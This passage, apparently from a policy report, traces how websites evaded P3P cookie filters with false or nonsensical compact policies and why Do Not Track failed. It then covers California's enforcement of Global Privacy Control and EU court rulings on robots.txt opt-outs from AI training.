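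One check was for tokens that don't exist, which the software found on 3,839 sites. The video site Hulu, for instance, sent OPTa, presumably meaning OTPa. Another check was for omissions. Unless a site claimed to hold no identifying data, it had to include at least one token each for purposes, recipients, retention, types of data and visitors' access to their records, and 6,402 sites left out at least one of these. The last check was for contradictions, such as a company claiming to telephone people to sell them things without collecting telephone numbers. The most common, on 3,977 sites, was a claim to analyse individuals without collecting anything that identifies them.

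11,176 sites (34%) failed at least one check. That percentage overstates how many people made a mistake, because six domains that hosted many sites accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies. Only 24% of domains failed a check. However, the checks did not catch false policies that were correctly written.

The eleven-token policy decoded above passed all three checks. A writer on the O'Reilly technology blog had recommended it in 2002 as a way to get a cookie past any privacy setting, and Leon and colleagues found it on 4,360 sites. They examined 30 of these by hand, including those of the software project Joomla and Harvard's economics department. They could find no written privacy policy for fifteen of the sites. None of the other fifteen sites' written policies properly matched the tokens, and five of those policies didn't mention cookies. If all 4,360 copies were untrue, the share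 of bad policies in the sample would rise from 34% to 47%.

Outside certification made no visible difference to error rates. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of them (34%) had errors, the same rate as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues infer that TRUSTe wasn't reviewing compact policies when it issued seals.

### Carelessness or evasion?

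Some of the errors were plainly accidents, of the kind people make when they are trying to write a real policy. Administrators swapped letters, writing TIA for TAI, or used CUS, which resembles an option in early drafts of P3P.

Other policies must have been deliberate. Amazon sent a single made-up token, AMZN. Facebook's entire policy in 2009 was the word HONK. By 2010 Facebook had replaced it with DSP LAW, two genuine tokens that covered how disputes are resolved but not how Facebook used data.

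Many administrators copied a policy from somebody else. Microsoft's support site recommended the policy CAO PSA OUR to developers whose pages lost their cookies when displayed inside a frame. This policy is invalid because it has no token for retention or types of data, yet Leon and colleagues found it on 2,756 sites, a quarter of all those with errors. Someone on the programmers' site Stack Overflow also posted an example policy, but warned readers that their own had to be truthful. The researchers found no copies of that example and attribute this to the warning, though they don't know how many developers had read the post.

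The best evidence about motive is how few sites published a full XML policy. P3P required one from every site with a compact policy, but Internet Explorer didn't consult it when deciding about cookies. A full policy could therefore help a site inform its visitors, but it didn't help get the site's cookies accepted. Only 21% of the sites with compact policies had a full one, and the share was 10% among those with faulty compact policies, against 27% for the rest.

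Leon and colleagues also report that 98% of the faulty policies got past Internet Explorer's default setting. This is weak evidence that the errors were deliberate. Over 99% of the policies without errors got past it too, so policies with random typing mistakes would have passed nearly as often.

The researchers conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to avoid the filter and didn't consider whether their policy was accurate. In Carson's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum describes how this happened. A webmaster noticed that a cookie had stopped working, treated it as a technical fault and found some code that fixed it, without realising that the code was a new privacy policy for the company. This hardly explains HONK, but it explains the thousands of copies better than fraud or typing errors do.

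### Google's policy that was not a policy

In February 2012, days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had bypassed the cookie settings in Apple's Safari browser, Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's as well. Google's compact policy was an English sentence beginning "This is not a P3P policy!", followed by a link to an explanation.

Internet Explorer tried to read the words as tokens, but it recognised none of them, and P3P required browsers to ignore unrecognised tokens. That left a policy with nothing objectionable in it, so the browser accepted the cookie. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) explains that a browser following the standard takes such a policy to mean that the site won't use the cookie for any purpose. That was false, although the sentence was true as a person would read it.

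Google replied, in a statement reproduced in MarTech's *Google*, that nobody could comply with Microsoft's request and still offer modern features, such as Facebook's "Like" buttons or signing in to other websites with a Google account. It said that it had been open about its approach, and that over 11,000 sites had invalid policies, many of them because of the advice on Microsoft's support site. It pointed out that these sites included Microsoft's live.com and msn.com.

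Facebook was doing the same thing. It stated in its header that it had no P3P policy and linked to its reasons, which Cubrilovic (2012) quotes in *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls*. Facebook said that W3C had suspended work on P3P several years earlier because most browsers didn't fully support it, and that the standard no longer reflected the technology in use. Cubrilovic searched an archive of headers from the 10,000 most popular sites and found invalid P3P policies on almost 500.

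Both companies were right that P3P was obsolete, but that was a reason to send no policy. Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies from sites that sent none. Google's point about modern features is fairer, because a "Like" button has to recognise a signed-in user on other companies' pages, and the browser's default setting was designed to block such cookies unless users had a choice. If Google had described its cookies accurately, Internet Explorer would probably have blocked them.

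Microsoft was in a weak position to complain. The researchers had published the loophole in 2010, and Chris Soghoian, a privacy researcher whom Google quoted, said Microsoft had done nothing to close it. Microsoft later added an option to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any compact policy containing an undefined token, but left it off by default. Even when turned on, the option would have stopped only the crudest evasions, such as HONK and Google's sentence. CAO PSA OUR and the O'Reilly policy would still have passed because they contain only defined tokens.

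### Why a false policy paid

The choices open to a company with a third-party cookie show how the default setting rewarded false policies.

| What the company sent | What Internet Explorer did with the cookie |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked it |
| An accurate policy: identifying data, no choice for the visitor | Blocked it |
| An accurate policy: identifying data, with an opt-in or opt-out | Accepted it |
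| The O'Reilly policy, whatever the company really did | Accepted it |
| A made-up word | Accepted it |

If a company used identifying data without offering users a choice, the browser blocked its cookie when the company sent an accurate policy or none, but accepted the cookie when the policy was false or nonsensical. The company could also have kept the cookie by changing its practices, but that took far more work than copying a line of code.

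P3P's designers expected the law to deal with false statements. Cranor and colleagues' specification forbids false or misleading policies, but it acknowledges that P3P has no technical means of making sites follow their policies and says that laws and self-regulation could enforce them. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wrote in 1999 that a company that broke such a promise would be committing fraud, and that software couldn't solve the problem.

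For most of P3P's life, a company that sent a false policy had little to fear, even though regulators had the powers they needed to act. At a W3C workshop in 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already acted against companies over deceptive written policies, and Leon and colleagues thought that it could do the same for machine-readable ones, but by 2010 it never had. In Britain, the privacy regulator asked Google for an explanation after Microsoft's accusation, according to Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies*. In 2015, users suing Facebook over tracking filed the study by Leon and colleagues as an exhibit.

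### Was P3P simply too complicated?

P3P was hard to use. Polonetsky doubted that many privacy professionals could write a P3P policy. Lorrie Faith Cranor, who helped write the standard and took part in most of the research on it, conceded to Carson that the compact tokens were too coarse. A company that collected both identifying and anonymous data but built profiles only from the anonymous data basically couldn't express this. An honest company could therefore have its cookies blocked because the tokens made its practices look worse than they were. Complexity accounts for the typing mistakes and some of the contradictions, and it made copying more tempting. But it doesn't explain why so many sites had no full policy, or why Amazon sent its own name.

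Limited browser support helps to explain why few websites published full P3P policies. Internet Explorer was the only major browser to make serious use of the standard. Netscape 7 could also filter cookies by their policies, but Safari and Chrome never adopted P3P. Cranor described a deadlock in which websites wouldn't write policies until browsers made good use of them, and browser makers were waiting for the websites. Limited support doesn't explain why the compact policies were false, and if more browsers had copied Internet Explorer's rule, the reward for a false policy would have been larger.

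Users didn't demand accurate policies either, which removed the last check on false ones. Cranor and colleagues cite informal surveys suggesting that very few people with Internet Explorer 6 knew about its P3P features, and most never changed the default setting.

### Privacy groups' objection, and the end of P3P

Some privacy groups had opposed P3P from the beginning because they feared it would keep Congress from passing a privacy law. The journalist Simson Garfinkel wrote in *Salon* in 2000 that P3P was politics, not technology, and that the Clinton administration and companies such as Microsoft would use it as an excuse to delay legislation. The World Privacy Forum agrees that industry supported P3P partly to avoid regulation. P3P's history doesn't show whether Congress would otherwise have acted, but the critics were right that self-regulation would leave nobody to punish false policies.

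P3P also seems to have done better where a law supported it. Besides the jump in adoption by US government sites, Cranor and colleagues found that sites in the European Union, which already had a data protection law, declared about half as many types of data collection as sites elsewhere. However, the EU finding relies on the sites' own declarations, and two thirds of US government sites still had no P3P policy in 2006.

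In November 2006 W3C's working group published P3P 1.1 as a note instead of a Recommendation, because too few software makers were willing to implement it. By 2013 Internet Explorer was the only mainstream browser that still supported P3P. W3C retired the specification on 30 August 2018 and told developers not to implement it.

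## Why did Do Not Track change so little?

W3C gave up on Do Not Track in January 2019, less than five months after it retired P3P. By then millions of people had switched the signal on, but nearly every website ignored it. American companies risked almost nothing by ignoring it, and honouring it meant giving up data that helped to sell advertisements. People who took part in the negotiations also blame Microsoft's decision to send the signal by default and the failure to agree on what "track" meant.

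### From a list to a header

In 2007 ten American consumer groups called for a national Do Not Track list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for people who don't want to hear from telemarketers. According to *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* (Hoyt, 2020), the proposed list would have contained the domains of companies that tracked people, so that browsers could block those domains. Such a list would have worked without the companies' cooperation.

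Nobody built it. In July 2009 Chris Soghoian, who later criticised Microsoft over P3P, and Sid Stamm tried a header instead. Stamm needed only a few minutes to write the first version, which added two lines to a browser's requests:

```
X-Behavioral-Ad-Opt-Out: 1
X-Do-Not-Track: 1
```

Soghoian wanted two lines because many advertising companies' opt-outs did only half the job. The companies stopped using a person's browsing to choose advertisements, but they went on recording it. Later designers kept a single header, so a request for a page now looked like this:

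```
GET /something/here HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
DNT: 1
```

A browser could also send "DNT: 0" for a user who accepted tracking, and it sent nothing for a user who hadn't chosen. Mozilla needed 13 lines of code to send the header, according to a figure quoted in *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (Schunter and Swire, 2013). Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari all offered the setting by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

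Because there was only one header, nobody could tell which of Soghoian's two requests the user was making. Suppose a visitor to the recipe site sends "DNT: 1", which also goes to the ad network with a banner on the page. The network might stop using her browsing history to choose ads but continue to record her visits. It might use the details of her visit to deliver the banner and then delete them. Or it might never give her browser a cookie with a unique number, so that it couldn't link this visit to her others.

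Fielding and Singer's specification of the Do Not Track header defines tracking but sets no rules for what recipients of the header must do. W3C left those rules to a second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), and most of the dispute was over that document. Aleecia McDonald, who co-chaired the negotiations until late 2012, said in AdMonsters' *Who's a First Party Anyway?* that the group had started with five definitions of Do Not Track and narrowed them to two, which were still "pretty far apart". Advertisers wanted it to mean "do not target", while privacy groups wanted it to mean "do not collect".

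### Who negotiated

W3C's working group first met in September 2011. Its members included publishers, advertising companies, browser makers, academics, a representative of European data protection regulators, and privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, already offered its own opt-out. People could refuse targeted advertising by clicking an icon beside an advertisement, but companies continued to collect their data. The opt-out was stored as a cookie, so clearing cookies erased it. By April 2013, fewer than 2 million of more than 300 million Americans were using it. At a White House event in February 2012, the DAA promised to add browser signals to this scheme and expected to finish within nine months.

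Both sides tried compromises. In June 2012 EFF, Mozilla and researchers from Stanford suggested sorting people into groups of at least 1,024 with similar interests. Companies could then aim advertisements at a group without being able to single out anyone in it. The industry was open to targeting groups but refused to give up cookies with unique numbers. Industry members discussed removing detailed browsing histories from the data used for marketing. Privacy groups turned this down because companies would still have kept the full histories for purposes such as security and accounting, in some cases for up to seven years.

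### Internet Explorer 10

In May 2012 Microsoft decided that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" by default. The DAA said its members need not honour signals sent by default. In a statement quoted by Consumer Watchdog, it argued that such a signal "represents browser-manufacturer choice".

Fielding and Singer's rule that the header must reflect a deliberate choice rests on the same argument. Recipients will respect the header only if they believe the user meant it, and they learn nothing about the person if every copy of a browser sends it. The working group agreed in June 2012 that browsers shouldn't send it by default. The final specification makes an exception for browsers that people choose because they protect privacy.

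Microsoft's lawyer Amy Colando later told the group that customers expected strong privacy protections to be "built into our technologies", according to Consumer Watchdog. Another argument for Microsoft's position is that a browser that sends no signal also has a default, and someone who has never opened the settings hasn't chosen to be tracked either. This is a good argument about what a law should presume, but Do Not Track was voluntary, so Microsoft couldn't make websites honour the signal.

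Some servers soon began discarding the signal. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, committed a change to the widely used server software Apache that deleted the header from any request by Internet Explorer 10. This also deleted the headers of users who did object to tracking, because they looked the same as everyone else's. Yahoo announced in October 2012 that it would ignore the browser's signal, according to a headline listed in *Stakeholders and High Stakes* (2018). A draft of the standard would have allowed this. AdExchanger's *The Explainer This Week's Do Not Track Meeting* quotes a passage from the draft that lets servers tell users they won't honour the signal from a browser known to offer no explicit choice. Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015.

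### The advertisers' counter-proposal

For a few weeks in 2013, the two sides seemed close to agreement. Just before the group's May meeting, the DAA's lawyer presented a framework that would have made ignoring the signal a breach of the DAA's own code and set some limits on data collection. In return, the industry wanted assurance that only users would turn the signal on. At the meeting, many members doubted that anyone could provide this assurance. Antivirus programs, browser add-ons and Wi-Fi routers could all add the header, and a website could not tell what had added it.

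In June, co-chair Peter Swire circulated a draft standard. It barred third parties such as ad networks from collecting, keeping, sharing or using data about a visitor who sent "DNT: 1", except for listed purposes such as security. The DAA and its allies submitted a rival text that defined tracking much more narrowly, as collecting and keeping the addresses a person visits across unrelated websites, in a form linked to that person or their device.

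Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained what the narrower definition would allow. A company could record that the browser with cookie number 1234 scored 4 for interest in off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. It could then delete the addresses it had used to work out the scores and choose advertisements using the scores alone. This would not count as tracking, even if the user had sent "DNT: 1", because no addresses remained. The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) explained to its clients that users who wanted no targeted advertising would also have had to use the industry's cookie-based opt-out.

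Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, said on a call on 3 July that the industry had once been willing to treat the Do Not Track signal as an opt-out. He said this was "no longer tenable" because the bureau's members were seeing the signal from 20–25% of users and expected 50% before long. Wiley mentioned predictions above 80%. Alex Fowler of Mozilla asked whether anyone had published evidence for these claims. Others replied that the number of users sending the signal shouldn't matter if they had really chosen it.

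McDonald objected that companies could claim to comply with Do Not Track while still tracking and profiling people who had asked them not to. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla preferred the June draft. Schunter and Swire rejected the industry's text on 15 July, mainly because the signal would not have changed targeting or data collection under that text. They acknowledged that the text had better rules for removing names and addresses from stored data, but those rules would have helped people who hadn't sent the signal just as much.

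Members soon began to leave the group. Jonathan Mayer of Stanford, one of the header's designers, resigned in protest at the lack of a timetable or a settled text. Swire left for a job at the White House. The DAA withdrew in September 2013, saying that the group could not produce a workable standard. Pfeifle, writing for an association of privacy professionals, reported that Swire agreed and no longer saw a path to a standard that both sides would support.

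The remaining members continued for more than five years. The work stopped because "adoption has not proceeded", according to W3C's closing notice (Jia, 2019).

### How many people sent it, and who listened

Estimates of how many people used the signal vary widely. In 2018 Gizmodo reported a Forrester Research survey in which a quarter of American adults said they used it, but only 9% of visitors to Gizmodo's group of sites were sending it. A November 2018 survey for the search company DuckDuckGo put the share at about 23%. DuckDuckGo's *The "Do Not Track" Setting Doesn't Stop You from Being Tracked* gives the sample as 503 adults, so chance could move the result by about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between 9% and 23%. Gizmodo's readers may be unusual, or many people may believe they have turned on a setting they haven't. Even 9% is far more than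 the share of Americans who used the industry's opt-out.

Few companies honoured the signal, and some of those later stopped.

| Company | Response to "DNT: 1" |
|---|---|
| Pinterest | Didn't use data from other sites to target advertisements; still acting on the signal in 2020 |
| Medium | Didn't send the visitor's data to third parties; still acting on the signal in 2020 |
| Twitter | Honoured it until May 2017 |
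| Reddit | Honoured it, then stopped |
| Yahoo | Honoured it, then stopped in 2014 |
| Google, Facebook | Never honoured it |

Pinterest and Medium interpreted the signal differently, so a user who sent it to both got a different response from each. The list also leaves out smaller sites. O'Neill, a member of the working group, wrote in 2016 that thousands of European sites took the signal into account when applying EU privacy rules.

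### Three explanations and the order of events

Arvind Narayanan, another of the header's designers, told Gizmodo that the threat of a federal law led the advertising industry to negotiate in about 2011. As the threat faded, the long negotiations became useful to the industry because they made it appear to be regulating itself. Privacy groups had made a similar complaint about P3P.

The early events fit Narayanan's explanation well. In *Do Not Track*, the FTC commissioner Rosch (2011) noted that Congress had several Do Not Track proposals before it in October 2011. The industry made its main promise at the White House four months later. The later events fit less well. In 2013 Senator Jay Rockefeller reintroduced a Do Not Track bill and held a hearing, and the FTC's chairwoman called a working system "long overdue". Perkins Coie warned that Congress might take up the matter again if the talks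 failed, but the DAA still left them. By then Rockefeller's bill had been stuck in committee since the spring, so perhaps the industry had correctly judged that it wouldn't pass. But Narayanan's explanation doesn't account for the industry's change of position between May and July 2013, when the prospects for legislation hardly changed.

The default explains that change better. The industry had been prepared to honour a signal that few people sent, and it withdrew the offer when it expected half of all users to send it. But the default can't explain the whole failure. Mayer and Narayanan (2012), in *The Trouble with ID Cookies*, wrote that the industry had held the same position for over a decade, since long before Internet Explorer 10. A company that objected to the default could ignore the signal from that browser and honour it from others, as Yahoo at first proposed to do. After Microsoft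 removed the default in 2015, the large companies that had dropped the signal or never honoured it continued to ignore it, and Twitter stopped honouring it two years later.

Companies usually blamed the lack of a definition. Yahoo said in 2014 that it had yet to see a single standard that was effective, easy to use and widely adopted, and Reddit and Twitter later gave similar reasons. But Yahoo had honoured the signal when there was no standard, and it stopped within days of W3C publishing a draft of the header's specification for final comments. eWeek's *Yahoo Backs Away From 'Do Not Track' Despite Its Promise* (2014) said Do Not Track had never been closer to becoming a standard. In 2015 W3C published proposed rules for compliance, which EFF opposed because of their loopholes, and EFF wrote a stricter policy. Companies then had two definitions to choose from, but hardly any adopted either.

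Another industry objection, made by Dennis Buchheim of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, was that Do Not Track gave users an all-or-nothing choice, with no way to exempt sites they trusted. But the specification does allow a site to ask a user for permission to track, and if the user agrees, the browser sends that site "DNT: 0" from then on. Few companies had a reason to build this, since they could track people without asking.

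None of the three explanations addresses what would have happened to a company that ignored a clear signal a user had plainly chosen to send. In the United States, the company would have faced no penalty. A telemarketer that called someone on the Do Not Call list, by contrast, risked a fine of up to $16,000 for each violation.

### Browsers drop the setting and block trackers

Apple removed Do Not Track from Safari in early 2019 because the signal could help companies to identify people. Trackers can recognise a browser without cookies by combining details such as its version, language and fonts, a technique called fingerprinting. If 9% of visitors send "DNT: 1", receiving it narrows a million possible people to 90,000, and each further detail narrows the group again. The header was therefore most useful for recognising the people who had asked not to be tracked. Olejnik thought Apple had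 chosen a bad moment, because regulators were at last considering rules that the signal could have helped to enforce. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has legal backing in some places.

Some people think Do Not Track's failure led to better protection from tracking. A researcher at the University of Oxford argues that browser makers learned from the failure not to rely on tracking companies' cooperation, and that Safari and Firefox began to block trackers instead. In 2018, Firefox's product lead, Peter Dolanjski, told Gizmodo that Mozilla was disappointed by how few sites had adopted the signal, so it planned protections that didn't depend on sites' cooperation. Firefox added protections against third-party cookies in September 2019.

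However, browsers were blocking some cookies and trackers long before Do Not Track failed. Internet Explorer 6 blocked some cookies in 2001, and Internet Explorer 9 included an optional tracker blocker in 2011. In mid-2013, while advertisers were still negotiating, Mozilla was already planning to block third-party cookies by default. In AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With Do Not Track*, Mayer said that blocking technology had given consumers the upper hand and that the industry should be more willing to compromise. The failure of the talks probably made Mozilla more determined to block trackers, but browser makers already had the idea. Apple announced its own tracking prevention in June 2017, after the talks had collapsed, but that timing is the only evidence that the collapse influenced Apple.

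EFF's browser extension, Privacy Badger, sends "DNT: 1" and blocks companies that appear to track people across sites, but it unblocks any company that publishes a promise to follow EFF's policy. Advertisers could therefore gain by honouring the request. By 2020, according to Hoyt, advertisers still hadn't widely adopted the scheme, perhaps because too few people used the extension for its blocking to affect them much.

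## What changes when the law requires a signal to be honoured?

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost a copy of Do Not Track, but several American states make companies obey it. A browser with the setting turned on adds one line to its requests:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

A server can ignore this line as easily as "DNT: 1". But in California, the line counts as a legal request under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets residents forbid a business from selling or sharing their personal information. Sharing here means passing the data to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites, even if no one pays for it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* reported that ten states would require websites to honour GPC or a similar signal before the end of 2025.

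Suppose the recipe site is big enough to fall under the California law, and a visitor from Los Angeles sends "Sec-GPC: 1". The site must stop passing her data to the ad network for cross-site advertising. The site itself may still record which recipes she reads and use that record. The signal's legal meaning is therefore narrower than the "do not collect" that privacy groups wanted for Do Not Track, but the site can't choose a different one.

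Since 1 January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm that they have honoured the signal, according to Grigsby's *GPC Opt Out* (2026). Grigsby complains that many cookie banners show this confirmation so confusingly that the confusion may be deliberate. Like a P3P policy, the confirmation is a site's description of its own behaviour, and it can be false. Secure Privacy's *Global Privacy Control GPC Compliance Audit*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance software, describes sites that displayed a confirmation but kept processing the visitor's data. It says that regulators from California, Colorado and Connecticut looked for this in a joint sweep in September 2025.

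### Fines and orders

California's attorney general fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC. Disney later paid $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), according to the audit quoted in Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has since brought its own cases. Its *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes the Hertz case and lists several others. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) covers the case against the vehicle maker Polaris.

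| Company | Year | Sum | What the regulator alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 2022 | $1.2 million | Ignored GPC |
| Tractor Supply | 2025 | $1.35 million | Gave visitors no effective way to opt out, including by browser signal |
| Polaris | 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals; its "Decline All" button set off a tracker belonging to Meta |
| Hertz | 2026 | $1.55 million | Failed to process browser signals or tell visitors how it handled them; made opting out needlessly hard |

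The Polaris investigation also led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its own privacy law.

Some larger penalties in California had little to do with browser signals. FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million in November 2026. According to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*, the company was accused of sharing visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out. General Motors paid $12.75 million over data from its customers' cars.

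A fine of $1.55 million is small for a company the size of Hertz, and the orders that come with the fines may matter more. Every quarter, Hertz must test whether its opt-outs work on different browsers and mobile devices. It must also list the tracking technologies on its sites and review any new one before adding it. When it publishes its figures on privacy requests, it must say how many opt-outs came from browser signals.

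The clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987, because it showed that it couldn't afford a multi-million-dollar fine. But CalPrivacy also gave it 30 days to stop selling Californians' device data to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies with a detailed list of obligations. A company that ignores GPC in California now risks both a fine and losing the use of its advertising data, at least temporarily, neither of which happened to companies that ignored Do Not Track.

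### How many websites comply

An early study, *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), examined 2,429 websites that offered visitors a link for opting out of the sale of their data. In November 2022, after the Sephora fine, only 212 of them (8.7%) also respected GPC. These sites had taken some trouble to follow California law, so ignorance of the law is not a good explanation for the low figure.

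In a later study, *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly crawled 11,708 sites and checked four kinds of privacy string, a short code in which a site records whether a visitor has opted out. If a site receives GPC and its string still shows that the visitor has not opted out, something has gone wrong. Cybersecurity Law Report says that a study of 11,000 sites found many that failed to turn GPC into an opt-out, and attributes some of the failures to misconfigured software. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that effective enforcement is important, especially against big publishers. Their method can miss sites like those Secure Privacy describes, which record an opt-out correctly but keep sending data.

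The company webXray reported that most popular websites still track people who have opted out. It also found that cookie banners certified by Google failed to stop Google from setting cookies after a visitor sent a standard opt-out signal. WebXray markets its software to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it has an incentive to find many. A cookie that appears after an opt-out also doesn't prove that anyone sold or shared data, as the law defines those terms.

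The studies show that a lot of non-compliance remained despite the legal duty. They don't cleanly measure how much enforcement changed compliance, because they sampled different sites and tested different things. Subtracting the 2022 figure from a later one would therefore be meaningless.

The best evidence that the law changed behaviour comes from an amendment that removed some sites from the CCPA's scope. In January 2023, one threshold for coverage rose from collecting data about 50,000 Californians to 100,000. Between November and January, the number of sites offering some way to opt out of sale rose from 2,429 to 2,737, but other sites removed their opt-out links, and most of those put nothing in their place. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* attributes the removals to sites that had dropped below the new threshold. If so, these companies offered an opt-out while the law required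 it and withdrew it within weeks of the requirement ending. The evidence concerns links, not GPC, and the explanation is an inference, but it doesn't depend on comparing two different decades.

### What else differs from Do Not Track

The two signals also differ in ways other than their legal backing. GPC had a definition from the start, whereas the Do Not Track negotiators never agreed on one. GPC also requires less of a company, so complying costs less. By the time states began to enforce it, many websites already had software that recorded visitors' privacy choices and could be connected to the new header. Any of these differences might have won GPC some voluntary support that Do Not Track never had, though probably not much, since Do Not Track gained little from the definitions it eventually got.

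The number of people sending the signal matters too. Advertisers dropped their offer to honour Do Not Track when they expected half of all users to send it, and GPC has not yet been tested at that level of use. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reports a survey in which 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on and 81% correctly understood what it does. But people often don't do what they say they would in a survey, particularly if they first have to find and install something.

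From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers operating in the state to offer an easy-to-use setting that sends an opt-out signal automatically. The act doesn't require browser companies to turn the setting on by default, as Microsoft did with Do Not Track in Internet Explorer 10. If many Californians turn it on, honouring GPC will become much more expensive for advertisers, and their response will make it clearer how much of today's compliance depends on few people opting out.

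### Refusing AI training in Europe

The European Union has given legal force to a different request, the opt-out from AI training. Copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns. Commercial AI developers can use this exception unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by "machine-readable means" for content online.

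The recipe site's owner can therefore add two lines to robots.txt that forbid GPTBot to fetch anything. OpenAI would then need a licence to copy the recipes for mining, whereas without those lines it could rely on the exception. This works only if the lines count as a valid reservation and the exception covers AI training, and courts have disagreed about both.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and comply with these reservations, whether or not a rightholder goes to court. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. Providers that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as the IETF standard defines it, and to respect other suitable machine-readable protocols.

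Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't the same as complying with EU copyright law. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) points out that the Code itself states this and leaves reservations made by other appropriate means in force. A company could obey every robots.txt file in Europe and still infringe copyright by overlooking a valid reservation made another way. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the European Commission consulted on which protocols should count, but it had not published a list by October.

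### What counts as machine-readable

EU countries have written the rule into national law in different words. In Germany, a reservation for online content is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, so it is arguably unclear whether a line in robots.txt is enough on its own. Slovakia's law doesn't prescribe a form, but courts have to interpret it in line with the directive.

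The leading German case concerns a reservation written in ordinary prose. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, with descriptions, for training AI. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures from a picture agency's site, whose terms of use barred automated programs. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg remarked, without having to decide the point, that a statement in natural language might be machine-readable. The copyright scholar João Quintais, whom Lawenda quotes, thinks this view contradicts the directive's explanatory text.

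In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg called the question disputed, described the legal requirement as open to any technology, and named robots.txt among the forms under discussion. It held that the agency's prose was not machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, this ruling is of little help in judging the same prose in 2025, because language models that can extract meaning from ordinary text had since become widely available. The argument is strong, because a company that sells software for understanding documents would struggle to argue that its own crawler can't understand "no AI training". But a crawler would have to find and interpret the terms of every site it visited, in every language, and could get some of them wrong.

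Kneschke's case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the hearing date as 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) says the court will announce its decision on 17 December.

Robots.txt has had mixed results in court. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in December 2024, in a case about a search engine. Five weeks earlier, the District Court of Amsterdam had ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient objection against a news monitoring service. In the five countries that Lawenda studied, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opt out by disallowing crawlers name only one company's crawlers. If other courts follow Amsterdam, those sites' files may reserve no rights against anyone else.

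### Does the opt-out cover training at all?

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought over song lyrics. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025), the mining exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made while training the model, because training does more than prepare for mining. On this view, a developer needs permission for the training stage even if the rightholder never opted out. Robots.txt would then matter only for collecting the data.

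An adviser to the EU's highest court has since leaned towards the opposite view. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles to train and run the chatbot Gemini. On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on this publisher's articles. He still discussed them, and provisionally found that applying the exception to training would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudice rightholders. If the Court eventually agrees, training without a licence will be lawful by default, and the reservation will be the rightholder's main defence.

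Szpunar was less accommodating about chatbots that fetch news articles while answering a question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised that such retrieval and reuse can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. OpenAI and others say that robots.txt may not apply to this kind of fetch. Even if they are right, they may still need a publisher's permission. The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

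### Robots.txt in American courts

American law has no general rule that makes an AI opt-out legally binding, so publishers have tried to apply older laws to robots.txt. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology news, accused OpenAI of violating this section by crawling pages that Ziff Davis's robots.txt files disallowed.

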